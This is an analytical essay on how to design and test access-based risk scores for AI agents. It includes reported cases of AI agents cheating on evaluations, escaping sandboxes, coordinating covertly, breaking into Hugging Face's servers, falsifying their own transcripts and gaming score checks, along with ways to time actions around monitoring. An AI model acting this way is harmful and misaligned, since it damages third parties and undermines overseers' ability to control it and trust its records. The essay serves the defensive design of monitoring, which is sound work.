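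Later in 2026, cheating made it almost impossible to state one model's ability. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

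METR's estimate depends on what it does with the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which made the interval very wide. METR considers none of the figures robust. It also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

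The designer of an access-based score would face a similar choice. Suppose an instance gives up a permission just before the company calculates its score, then requests the permission again soon afterwards. The company can count the permission anyway, accept the lower score, or leave the instance out. If the instances that do this are the ones with the most access, leaving them out removes the cases the score is meant to find.

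### Testing the response to an access-based score

None of the experiments above gave a model an access-based score that it could lower by changing its permissions, so their results don't show how an agent would respond to one. A more cautious agent might request fewer permissions, which would lower both its score and its risk, while an agent trying to avoid the delay of a review might lower only its score. A company could test this by randomly assigning instances to three groups and giving every group the same tasks.

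| Group | Does the limit apply? | Does the agent know about the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No |
| Undisclosed | Yes | Only what it can infer from refusals and reviews |
| Disclosed | Yes | Yes, including what the score counts and where the limit is |

The company can calculate scores for the first group afterwards from its records, with no consequences for the agents. Comparing the absent and undisclosed groups shows the effect of the limit, including anything agents infer from interruptions. Comparing the undisclosed and disclosed groups shows the effect of telling them. Agents in the absent and undisclosed groups see the same things until the first interruption, so any earlier difference between the groups is due to chance or a fault in the experiment.

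The tasks have to offer agents both a way to improve and a way to game the score. This example uses the points from the fleet of five agents, with the limit still at 6. An instance starts with computing (4 points) and internet access (1), and uses them to reprocess a batch of old invoices. After that it no longer needs computing, but to save the results it needs a database password from the credential store (3), which would bring its score to 8.

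| What the instance does | Highest score of any one instance, s | Highest score for combined access, p | p − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the credential store and waits for a review | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gives up computing, then requests the credential store | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Has a second instance read the password and pass it on | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The individual score, s, is the same whether the instance gives up computing or uses a second instance, so the company needs the combined score, p, to distinguish the two. The agents have improved if disclosure lowers s and p by the same amount, and have gamed the score if it lowers only s. Some agents will delegate work for speed even when they know nothing about a score, so the company should look at how much the average of p − s rises with disclosure, not just whether it is above zero.

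These totals depend on what agents request, keep and share, and the company should also record each separately. It should count refused requests as well as granted ones, because a limit reduces the permissions that agents hold even if they ask for just as many. For permissions kept, it should measure how long an agent holds a permission after last using it. Giving the agent a second task later would show whether it asks for the permission again as soon as scoring ends. Sharing includes copied credentials, sub-agents given access, and results that one instance obtains for another.

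Access records can supply most of this, but a person or a model has to read the agents' messages to decide whether one instance did restricted work for another. That reader shouldn't know which group a run belongs to. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals in six languages, hid the experimental condition from its judge model. Native speakers who checked the judge mostly agreed with it, but they agreed much less in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. One ambiguous task could distort the result, so a company should check a sample of the judgements on every task.

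Agents may read the message about the score as a warning and become more careful about everything, as with the note in *Value Leakage*, rather than just trying to lower their score. To separate the two effects, the company can run two versions of the score, one that gives most weight to computing and another that gives most weight to internet access, and tell one group of agents about each version. If each group cuts back mainly on what its version weights most, the agents are responding to the score. If both groups cut back on everything, the message has probably made them more cautious in general. The company should also try several wordings of the message, because Zhuang and Aranguri's results depended heavily on what the model thought it was being tested for.

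Agents might also recognise the experiment as a test, and all three groups could then behave unusually well. Randomly assigning instances that do real work, with the ordinary safeguards in place, would reduce this problem. Where that is too risky, the company can remove the message about the score from the finished records, show them to fresh copies of the model and ask, much as Li and colleagues did, whether they came from a test. If one group's records look more like tests than another's, the groups differed in more than the score.

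The number of runs needed depends on how common sharing is. Suppose 5% of undisclosed runs involve passing access to another instance, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 430 runs in each group. If the rates are 1% and 2%, which is closer to what CAISI found on most of its tests, it needs about 2,300. Both figures assume runs are independent, but an agent tends to exploit or miss the same loophole each time it repeats a task. The company would therefore learn more from adding more varied tasks than from repeating a few tasks thousands of times.

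## Checking the score against a recorded incident

An experiment can show how agents respond to a score, but not whether the score predicts harm. To check that, a designer can run a *back-test*, which means taking a past incident and calculating what the score would have been before it happened. One well-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has reported that OpenAI was using an access-based score at the time, so a designer can use the incident to check what such a score would have predicted, but not how agents would have responded to it.

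### The intrusion and the reports on it

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In each task, the agent gets a description of a security flaw in a piece of software and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a *flag*. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block such work. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another. But the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week later.

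OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions. Most were too long to read in full, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although it was one of the models under investigation. They caught several of its errors, expect that they missed others, and cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text marks it.

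### The score at launch

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, an internal repository from which agents install software packages. A shared credential adds the same amount to every agent's score. According to OpenAI, on 26 June agents found a flaw that let them use the shared credential to obtain an administrator's credential. Their reachable access therefore included control of the whole repository, although their held access was only permission to use it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable parts of the repository. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

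Neither report lists what each agent had access to from then on. Both describe agents with a command line in their own sandbox and enough access to the repository to install packages. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent needed no more than this to post messages for other agents. OpenAI says that network rules varied between workloads, so access may have differed somewhat, but neither report describes any differences among the ExploitGym agents. Their access was probably the same or nearly the same. If so, an access-based score would have given tens of thousands of agents the same number at launch and could not have ranked them.

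Under the points used for the fleet of five agents, that number would have been 0. The agents had no permission to start computing jobs outside their sandboxes, read a credential store, load model weights or use the internet. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula gives a higher number, but still the same one for everybody. Suppose the command line counts as a tool that makes reversible changes (2.5) and the repository as one that reads internal data (0.5), so T = 3. Nobody approved individual actions, so A = 5. The score is then

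R = 0.6 × I × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3I + 1.2.

Raising the impact rating from 4 to 5 increases every agent's score from 13.2 to 16.2 and moves every agent from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

About 700 agents joined the attack, which is no more than 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. A limit that flagged no agents would have missed the attack. If it had flagged all of them, OpenAI would have had a reason to strengthen the sandbox, but reviewers could not have used the flags to decide which agents to watch.

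The agents differed in other ways that were related to their behavior. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. By these figures, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to use the board. The benchmark's creators had already suggested that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have taken task difficulty into account at launch. The research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, but this doesn't show that it was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model.

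Instructions may matter even more. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the tests used the instructions and agent software from its public products. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and the different software may also have changed the agents' tools. Still, a score based on permissions would miss most of a difference like this.

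### How the agents' access grew

Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt repository. They later gained much freer access by using flaws in it that OpenAI had not known about. That evening, an agent with an impossible task used storage in the repository to start what became the main message board. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by the end of 13 July. The agents shared discoveries, assigned one another work, and passed on notes when one was about to run out of budget.

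On 9 July, agents took control of a computer that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal. The next morning, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the platform, then posted the credentials on the board. The figure of 14 comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials. Either way, the post gave every agent on the board access to other people's accounts.

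Early on 11 July, agents used this access and a flaw in Hugging Face's systems to obtain credentials for its production servers, and they posted those credentials too. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of the servers. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours later. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

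Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Use of the board was therefore a far better predictor than anything a score could have counted at launch. It isn't possible to say how much better, because most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board and contain little about agents that never found it. The agents also copied and recruited one another, so their decisions to join were not hundreds of independent tests of the prediction.

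### A score recomputed each day

OpenAI had not granted the agents any of this new access, so a daily score based on granted permissions would have been the same on 13 July as on 7 July. The result is very different if the score counts everything the agents could use between them. The table shows the fleet's points on that basis at 00:00 UTC each day. It counts the rented computer as computing, and the board as a credential store once agents had posted credentials there.

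| Start of | What the agents could use between them | Score from granted permissions | Score from combined access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | The package repository | 0 | 0 |
| 9 July | Also the internet (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 10 July | Also a rented computer (4) and posted credentials (3) | 0 | 8 |
| 11 July | Also Hugging Face user credentials | 0 | 8 |
| 12 July | Also control of some Hugging Face servers | 0 | 8 |

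The combined score passes the limit of 6 at the start of 10 July, more than 28 hours before agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on 11 July. The calculation benefits from hindsight, since a designer in June might not have thought to count a hijacked computer as computing or a message board as a credential store.

The score also stays at 8 while the situation gets much worse, because a credential store is worth 3 points whether it contains one leaked key or the keys to a company's production servers. Daily scoring is also slow compared with the agents, which first extracted data, ran their first commands and obtained administrator-level access within about 20 hours. Most of that time fell between two midnight scores. A score that counted only access to Hugging Face's own servers would have shown no access at the start of 11 July, and the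 agents were already deep inside those servers by the next midnight.

A combined score would have needed several kinds of record. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, so OpenAI would have had to look at the requests the repository made for the agents. To count the credentials, OpenAI would have had to read what agents were storing in the repository. The rented computer and the Hugging Face servers belonged to other organisations, so no list of OpenAI permissions would have included them, and OpenAI would have had to learn about that access from the agents' transcripts or from the owners.

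OpenAI already had some of the necessary information. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise how significant the communication was.

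A score could have used those findings only if someone had added them to its map of what agents could reach. Even then, an up-to-date map might have shown no routes out, because OpenAI believed on 7 July that it had closed the known ones. A designer could allow for this by still counting a route for some time after it is closed, because agents that got through a service once may find another way through it.

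On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts in the repository, and responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July. A simple daily comparison of the repository's accounts with those staff had set up could have revealed the new ones on 27 June, eight days sooner. The same check might have failed on 13 July, when agents stole a signing key and forged an administrator's credential, because a forged credential doesn't necessarily add an account.

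Finding out which agent had what access is harder than adding up the group's access. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts to find who wrote them. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, and a likely or certain source in another six. They did this after the event, with nearly complete transcripts, in an investigation that used about $400,000 of computing credits. The names on the board did not prove identity, because agents chose their own. One agent impersonated another by accident, and some later began signing their messages cryptographically. OpenAI could have calculated a total for the whole test without knowing who wrote each message, but it would have needed to know that to decide which agents to stop individually.

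OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The combined score in the table gives about as much warning, and both estimates rely on hindsight. An advantage of monitoring reasoning is that it can detect a plan before the agent has obtained the access to carry it out.

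### Gaming a check that did not exist

The agents worked hard to game a scoring system that was unrelated to their access. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without using the security flaw. Wijk and colleagues believe that an agent could have passed by submitting this flag. But the agents had been warned in the task instructions that other methods would fail, and they concluded from the paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

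METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents put nearly all their effort into convincing this scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

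At least 20% of the agents in the dataset clearly showed interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. Some agents developed ways to make a transcript show a false command or result. Wijk and colleagues found such falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they saw were small tests, such as making a command that should have printed one word appear to print another. They saw no agent use the method to hide something important, but a successful attempt would have been hard to find. Agents also tried to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, apparently without success up to 13 July.

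Altering the transcripts was gaming, because it didn't change how the agents had solved their tasks. The incident is weaker evidence of how agents would treat an access-based score. The grader decided whether an agent passed its task, while a high access score might only make an agent wait for a review. Many of the agents in the incident also had tasks they could not complete honestly, whereas an agent can often lower a high access score honestly by giving up a permission it no longer needs. Designers should therefore worry most about cases where an agent cannot finish its task without going over the limit.

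The incident shows that keeping a score secret may not prevent gaming. These agents responded to a check they inferred from a warning and a published paper, and they were wrong about it. In the *Value Leakage* experiment, a note about evaluation made models less biased, but here expecting a check led many agents to work on how their behaviour would look.

### Records that agents can alter

Suppose a company works out which permissions its agents are using by reading their transcripts. An agent that can falsify entries could use a stolen credential while the transcript shows it listing files. The score would then be too low, and recalculating it more often from the same transcript wouldn't help.

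The two reports seem to disagree about how far this problem went at OpenAI. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The reports may refer to different logs, but neither explains the difference, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. A designer can test which logs are vulnerable by falsifying a harmless entry and checking where the false version appears.

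Records outside the sandbox are safer, but agents may gain access to those too. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's repository. They also read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they changed any monitoring records. Wijk and colleagues think agents could probably have edited or deleted messages on the board by then, although they consider it unlikely that this materially changed their copy. Designers should therefore list the permissions that would let an agent change each input to a score. The company should stop relying on an input once any agent in the group may have one of those permissions.

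It also helps to compare records from different systems. If the repository logged a request from a sandbox that the agent's transcript doesn't show, at least one of the records is wrong or incomplete. This comparison works only if the repository can distinguish the agents, which is another reason to give each one its own credential. A gap in a transcript is a reason to investigate an agent, but it doesn't prove that the agent altered anything. Wijk and colleagues estimate that sandbox resets erased 3–4% of these agents' activity after the agents had found the board.

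## Scoring an agent that appears to hold little access

The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have scored 0 at launch on the fleet's points. An agent can score low because its task needs little access, because it has given up access it had finished with, or because it has a route to more access that the score doesn't count. The score is wrong only in the third case. If the agent got there by exchanging access that counts for access that doesn't, it has gamed the score. All three cases can produce the same score, so a designer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as how much access agents take when nobody is scoring them.

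### How much privilege agents use by default

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools. Any of the six can complete the task, but three have broader powers than the task needs, such as administrator access. The first call to each narrower tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool works. A scenario counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a broader tool within five turns, before it has tried all three narrower ones.

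Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were all below 10%. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrower tool and in 35 after trying two. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a course. When the enrolment service was briefly unavailable, the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although retrying the first tool would have worked.

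*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, online shopping and file management. In the first of its two parts, the model chooses one of 20 *skills*, which are written instructions for a type of task, including its limits and usual tools. Models failed between 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of the time, mostly by choosing a skill with more privilege than the request needed. In the second part, the model receives a skill and chooses from all the tools in that area. Between 43.8% and 61.2% of these choices were over-privileged, depending on the model.

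In the second part, Gemini 3 Flash chose over-privileged tools in 4.5% of cases when the right tools were obvious, and in 97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details to call. The second part's rates probably overstate the problem, because it counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even one with no more power than the right tool.

The two benchmarks also give very different rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was over-privileged in 14 of ToolPrivBench's 544 scenarios (2.6%), calculated from its rates for each type of risk, and in 56.0% of cases in the second part of FORTIS. A company therefore has to measure a normal rate on its own tasks instead of taking one from either benchmark. It also has to compare rates only between similar tasks, because, as *SkillScope* (2026) points out, the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive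 in another.

In both benchmarks, the agents chose among tools that were already available to them. An access-based score counts every tool an agent can use, so picking the narrower one doesn't lower the score. The results matter for the score mainly when an agent has to request the broader tool. Even so, they suggest that most models don't limit their own privilege unless something makes them. If an instance holds much less access than others doing the same task, and this began after it learned about the score, it has departed from that default. The company should find out whether it gave the access up or found another route to it.

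### Training agents to use less privilege

Developers can also change the default, but ordinary safety training doesn't reliably do so. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

They then trained models to use less privilege, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The basic reward was 1 for completing the task with narrower tools alone, 0.3 for trying every narrower tool without being able to complete the task with them alone, and −1 for using a broader tool too early. The over-privilege rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss of general ability. But in both training and the test, the first call to a narrower tool failed and the second worked. The model may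 have learned partly to retry once, which would help less when a fault lasts longer.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports training that worked well on similar tasks but did not carry over to ToolPrivBench. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks that involved running commands and calling tools. In 2,896 runs on new tasks, successful runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of the total, and the model also completed more tasks. On ToolPrivBench, the original model was over-privileged in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained one in 45.0%. The gap widened only when the prompt told both models to mind their privileges, which lowered the rates to 41.2% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one.

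These figures come from the best of three training runs. After another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, the trained model's rate without the special prompt fell to 38.1%. Tu and Tu suggest that in unfamiliar settings the model needs explicit instructions before it applies what it has learned. If so, an agent might be restrained in a company's pre-deployment tests but much less so in its daily work, without intending to mislead.

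Training could also teach a model to avoid only the kinds of privilege that the training penalises. Yang and colleagues based their reward on each tool's label, so a model that did something drastic with a tool labelled as narrow would still have earned the full reward. Tu and Tu made this harder, because their software checked each action before it ran and then checked its effects, such as changed files. Neither study tested whether trained models switch to unpenalised routes.

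A company could test whether a model's restraint is real by giving the original and trained models tasks with an extra option, such as a command line that is as powerful as the penalised tool but was not penalised in training. If the trained model uses the penalised tool less than the original does and the command line more, it has learned to look restrained. If its total use of broad powers falls, it has become more restrained, at least on those tasks.

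### Calculating reachable access

A company can also check a low score by working out what the agent's access could lead to, without interpreting its behaviour. Security researchers often map permissions as a graph, with links showing what each permission gives access to. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorisation problems in AI agents, describes methods that define the possible scope of harm as everything a user or program can reach on such a graph. The calculation has three steps.

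1. List the permissions the agent holds.
2. Add everything that those permissions unlock, alone or in combination.
3. Repeat the second step with the longer list until nothing new appears.

Let R₀ be the access the agent holds, and let U(R) be everything that a set of permissions R unlocks. Each round calculates Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ U(Rₖ), and the search stops when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. It always stops, because every round but the last adds at least one permission and the company has a finite number of them.

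Agent B in the fleet of five holds only the credential store, which gives it a score of 3. Suppose the store contains a cloud key that can start computing jobs and a password for the storage that holds the model weights. The password works only from the company's computing machines, which have no internet connection.

| Round | What B can newly use | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Credential store (3) | B holds it | 3 |
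| 1 | Computing (4) | The cloud key is in the store | 7 |
| 2 | Model weights (2) | B has the password and now a machine where it works | 9 |
| 3 | Nothing | | 9 |

B's score rises from 3 to 9, which is above the limit of 6 and above A's score of 7. B can now also start a copy of the model, since it has both computing power and the weights. A search that stopped after one round would have missed this.

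The same map shows what a proposed fix would achieve. *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing authority that agents have delegated to one another, defines the effect of a withdrawal as

S = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R).

Here G is the map, R is the set of links the company removes, and S is the access that was reachable before the removal but not after. If the company cancels the cloud key, B loses computing, and with it the only place where the storage password works, so its score falls to 3. If the company cancels only the password, B can no longer start a copy, but its score falls only to 7, which is still above the limit. If the store contains a second cloud key that does the same job, cancelling the first one achieves nothing.

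### Missing routes and too many high scores

The score is only as accurate as the map of the agent's access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause a system to do, directly or through a tool. They point out that the software that issues permissions can measure only what it has issued, so it misses credentials built into tools and tokens that a tool's server has kept from earlier work. To find these, a company usually has to inspect each tool, and repeat the inspection when the tool changes.

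However carefully a company inspects its systems, its map of what an agent can reach will leave out flaws that nobody has discovered. When OpenAI's agents turned a shared credential into an administrator's on 26 June, they used a link that would not have been on any map the day before. A low reachable score therefore means only that the company knows of no route to anything more dangerous.

The opposite problem is that the search can find routes for almost every agent. Suppose a developer pasted a password for the credential store into an internal guide that all five agents can read. Without the password, agents A to E have reachable scores of 7, 9, 4, 3 and 0. With it, their scores are 10, 9, 9, 10 and 9. All five are then over the limit, and their scores are so similar that they are little help to reviewers in ranking the agents.

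These scores are correct, and they show that the company should cancel one password instead of reviewing five agents. But in a large company with hundreds of such links, the ranking could be useless for months. One response is to give less weight to access that takes more steps to reach. If each step halves the points, B scores 3 for the store, 2 for computing and 0.5 for the weights. The total of 5.5 puts B below the limit, even though B can still start a copy.

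An agent can read a password and use it within seconds, so not every step is a serious enough obstacle to justify halving the points. It would be safer to apply the limit to the full reachable score and use the number of steps only to decide which agents to review first. The company could also mark which links need only a password and which would require an agent to break into something, then calculate the score with and without the links that require a break-in.

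### When a rule rewards a real reduction

Agents may also respond to a score they can reach, so the designer needs to know which responses it encourages. Research on this problem, called *strategic classification*, is usually about people. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a lender that wants to approve as many good loans as possible, including loans to people who improve because of the lending rule, without approving bad ones.

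The best rule can be hard to find even with full information. Ahmadi and colleagues give an efficient method for approving as many good loans as possible, and no bad ones, in a model where each applicant has a set of separate options. The same problem is NP-hard in their full linear model, where the rule adds up weighted features much as an access-based score adds up points, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

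*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines a rule as rewarding improvement if people's responses to it make the true outcome better on average, and as rewarding gaming otherwise. The rule doesn't have to measure a cause of the outcome. For example, deleting a line from a list of permissions doesn't itself make anyone safer, but a rule based on the list rewards improvement if the easiest way to remove the line is to cancel the permission. The same rule rewards gaming if the agent can more easily pass the permission to a sub-agent that the rule doesn't count.

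A stricter limit sometimes leads agents to improve instead of gaming the score. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that improvement takes more effort than gaming but usually changes the score more. Suppose an agent scores 8, and can take off at most 3 points by gaming or 6 by improving. Gaming can bring the score down to 5, which meets a limit of 6, but only improvement can meet a limit of 4. In their model, a firm that expects gaming sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't, and more people improve as a result. Some gaming remains, however. An agent that starts at 6 can still meet the limit of 4 by gaming its score down to 3.

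Their assumption probably fails for a score based on held access, because handing a permission to an uncounted sub-agent lowers the score as much as cancelling the permission. If gaming works as well as improvement and is easier, an agent that cares only about its score will always game it, and no limit will change that. The company has to change what the score counts so that gaming lowers it by less.

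Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, reach a similar conclusion for a single decision, but show that improvement can be worthwhile over a series of decisions. In their model, most of an improvement carries over to the next test, while the effort of gaming has to be repeated. Suppose a real reduction in access takes 3 units of effort the first time and 0.3 each time after that, and gaming takes 1 unit every time. After four rounds, improvement has taken 3.9 units and gaming 4, and the gap grows with each further round. The result also depends on the tests becoming harder in small steps and on larger rewards for passing the later ones.

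This argument only partly applies to access. An agent that drops a permission before each scoring has to keep doing so, but one that hands the permission to a sub-agent may need to do that only once. Many instances also finish their task and shut down long before a fourth round. The long-run incentive matters more for developers, who deploy agents repeatedly, and perhaps for a model that a company trains over many tasks.

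### Fewer permissions or permissions revoked for good

Suppose the company interrupts agents less often if they reduce their access. It could reward them for holding fewer permissions, or only for giving up permissions they can't get back. An agent that holds both computing and the credential store has a held score of 7. Its reachable score is 9 because it could also use the store to get to the weights.

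| Change | Fall in held score | Fall in reachable score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives up computing and keeps the store | 4 | 0 |
| The agent gives up the store, which it has never read, and keeps computing | 3 | 5 |
| The agent gives up computing and the company cancels the cloud key | 4 | 6 |

After the first change, the agent can still use the cloud key in the store to do everything it could do before. A reward for fewer permissions would encourage gaming, because it would be as large for this change as for the third and larger than for the second.

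Even if the company made the first change permanent by cancelling the agent's own permission for good, the agent could still start jobs with the key. Access is therefore "revoked for good" only when no route to it remains on the map. The company can check this by repeating the search after each change, and can reward only the fall in the reachable score. In this example, it would reward the second and third changes but not the first.

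An agent can also keep access through credentials it has already read. If it read the store before giving it up, it may still have the cloud key and the storage password, so its reachable score falls only to 6, still at the limit. Parkinson and colleagues address a related problem by recording the kinds of data a session has had access to. They keep this record after the permission ends, until the operator discards the agent's context and memory. Before lowering a score, a company should likewise discard the session or replace every credential the agent could have read.

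Rewarding reductions could also encourage an agent or its developer to request extra permissions at the start and give them up later. Agents may often have permissions to spare. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. The company can avoid creating this incentive by basing interruptions on current reachable access and giving no credit for reductions.

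An agent may also resist giving up a permission for good because it might need it again and have to wait for approval. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that separates returning a permission early from losing it permanently. Each agent has a limited budget that shrinks while it holds extra permissions, and it can stop this by returning them early. The agent's owner reviews permissions that have gone unused for a long time and decides whether to remove them permanently. Nobody has tested the system, and its designers say it is an open question whether agents would respond to the shrinking budget. The owner's review would still work if they didn't, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

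A company can also withhold permissions from the start. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that was never created for it, however capable the agent is. That is true, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials nobody had issued to them, so the company still has to search for other routes to the access it withheld.

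## Scoring access acquired only when it is needed

A company that withholds permissions at the start has to grant some of them later, when a task requires them. Granting them just in time means a stolen credential soon expires. If theft is equally likely at any point in a key's life, a thief can use a one-year key for six months on average, and a 30-minute key for 15 minutes. But most snapshots of an agent's permissions will miss access this brief.

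### Agent E's half hour

Agent E in the fleet of five has no standing access, so it scores 0. Suppose it obtains computing (4 points) and the model weights (2) for 30 minutes once a day, uses them to test the company's model, and returns them. During that half hour its score is 6, equal to the limit. A day has 1,440 minutes, so E's average score over the day is 6 × 30/1,440 = 0.125. A check at a random moment has a 30/1,440 chance, or about 2.1%, of finding the access.

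If the company calculates scores at midnight and E does its tests at noon, E scores 0 every day. It would score the same if it had learned about the midnight check and moved its tests to avoid it. Only the second case is gaming, but the snapshots are identical. Checks at random times are harder to avoid, but the company would need many of them. 30 random checks would have a 53% chance of all missing E's access, and it would take 143 to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

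The system that grants just-in-time access can log every grant, so the company doesn't have to catch E in the act. The log shows when E asked for access, but not why it asked at that time. To find out whether agents are avoiding the check, the company can change the scoring time for a randomly chosen half of them without changing their tasks. If those agents' requests shift away from the new time and the others' don't, some agents are timing their requests around the score. The test works only if the agents can learn the new time.

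### Banks that shrink at year-end

Banks provide good evidence that a known scoring date can change behaviour. Each year, regulators score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do to the financial system. The score is roughly a bank's share of the activity of all the banks assessed, in basis points (hundredths of one percent). A bank that scores 130 or more is a *global systemically important bank* and needs extra capital to absorb losses. The requirement rises in steps as the score increases, mostly every 100 basis points, and the ECB (2023) notes that these jumps can motivate banks to reduce their scores. Most of the inputs are year-end balance-sheet figures, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking briefly at the end of December, which is a form of *window dressing*.

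In the European Central Bank working paper *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro-area banks between 2014 and 2017. The average bank's score fell by 0.3 basis points in the fourth quarter. The fall was 3.1 basis points larger for banks that had to report their figures for the assessment, and another 8.2 larger for the eight that were systemically important. For those eight, the full drop was 11.6 basis points, more than a tenth of the distance between two steps.

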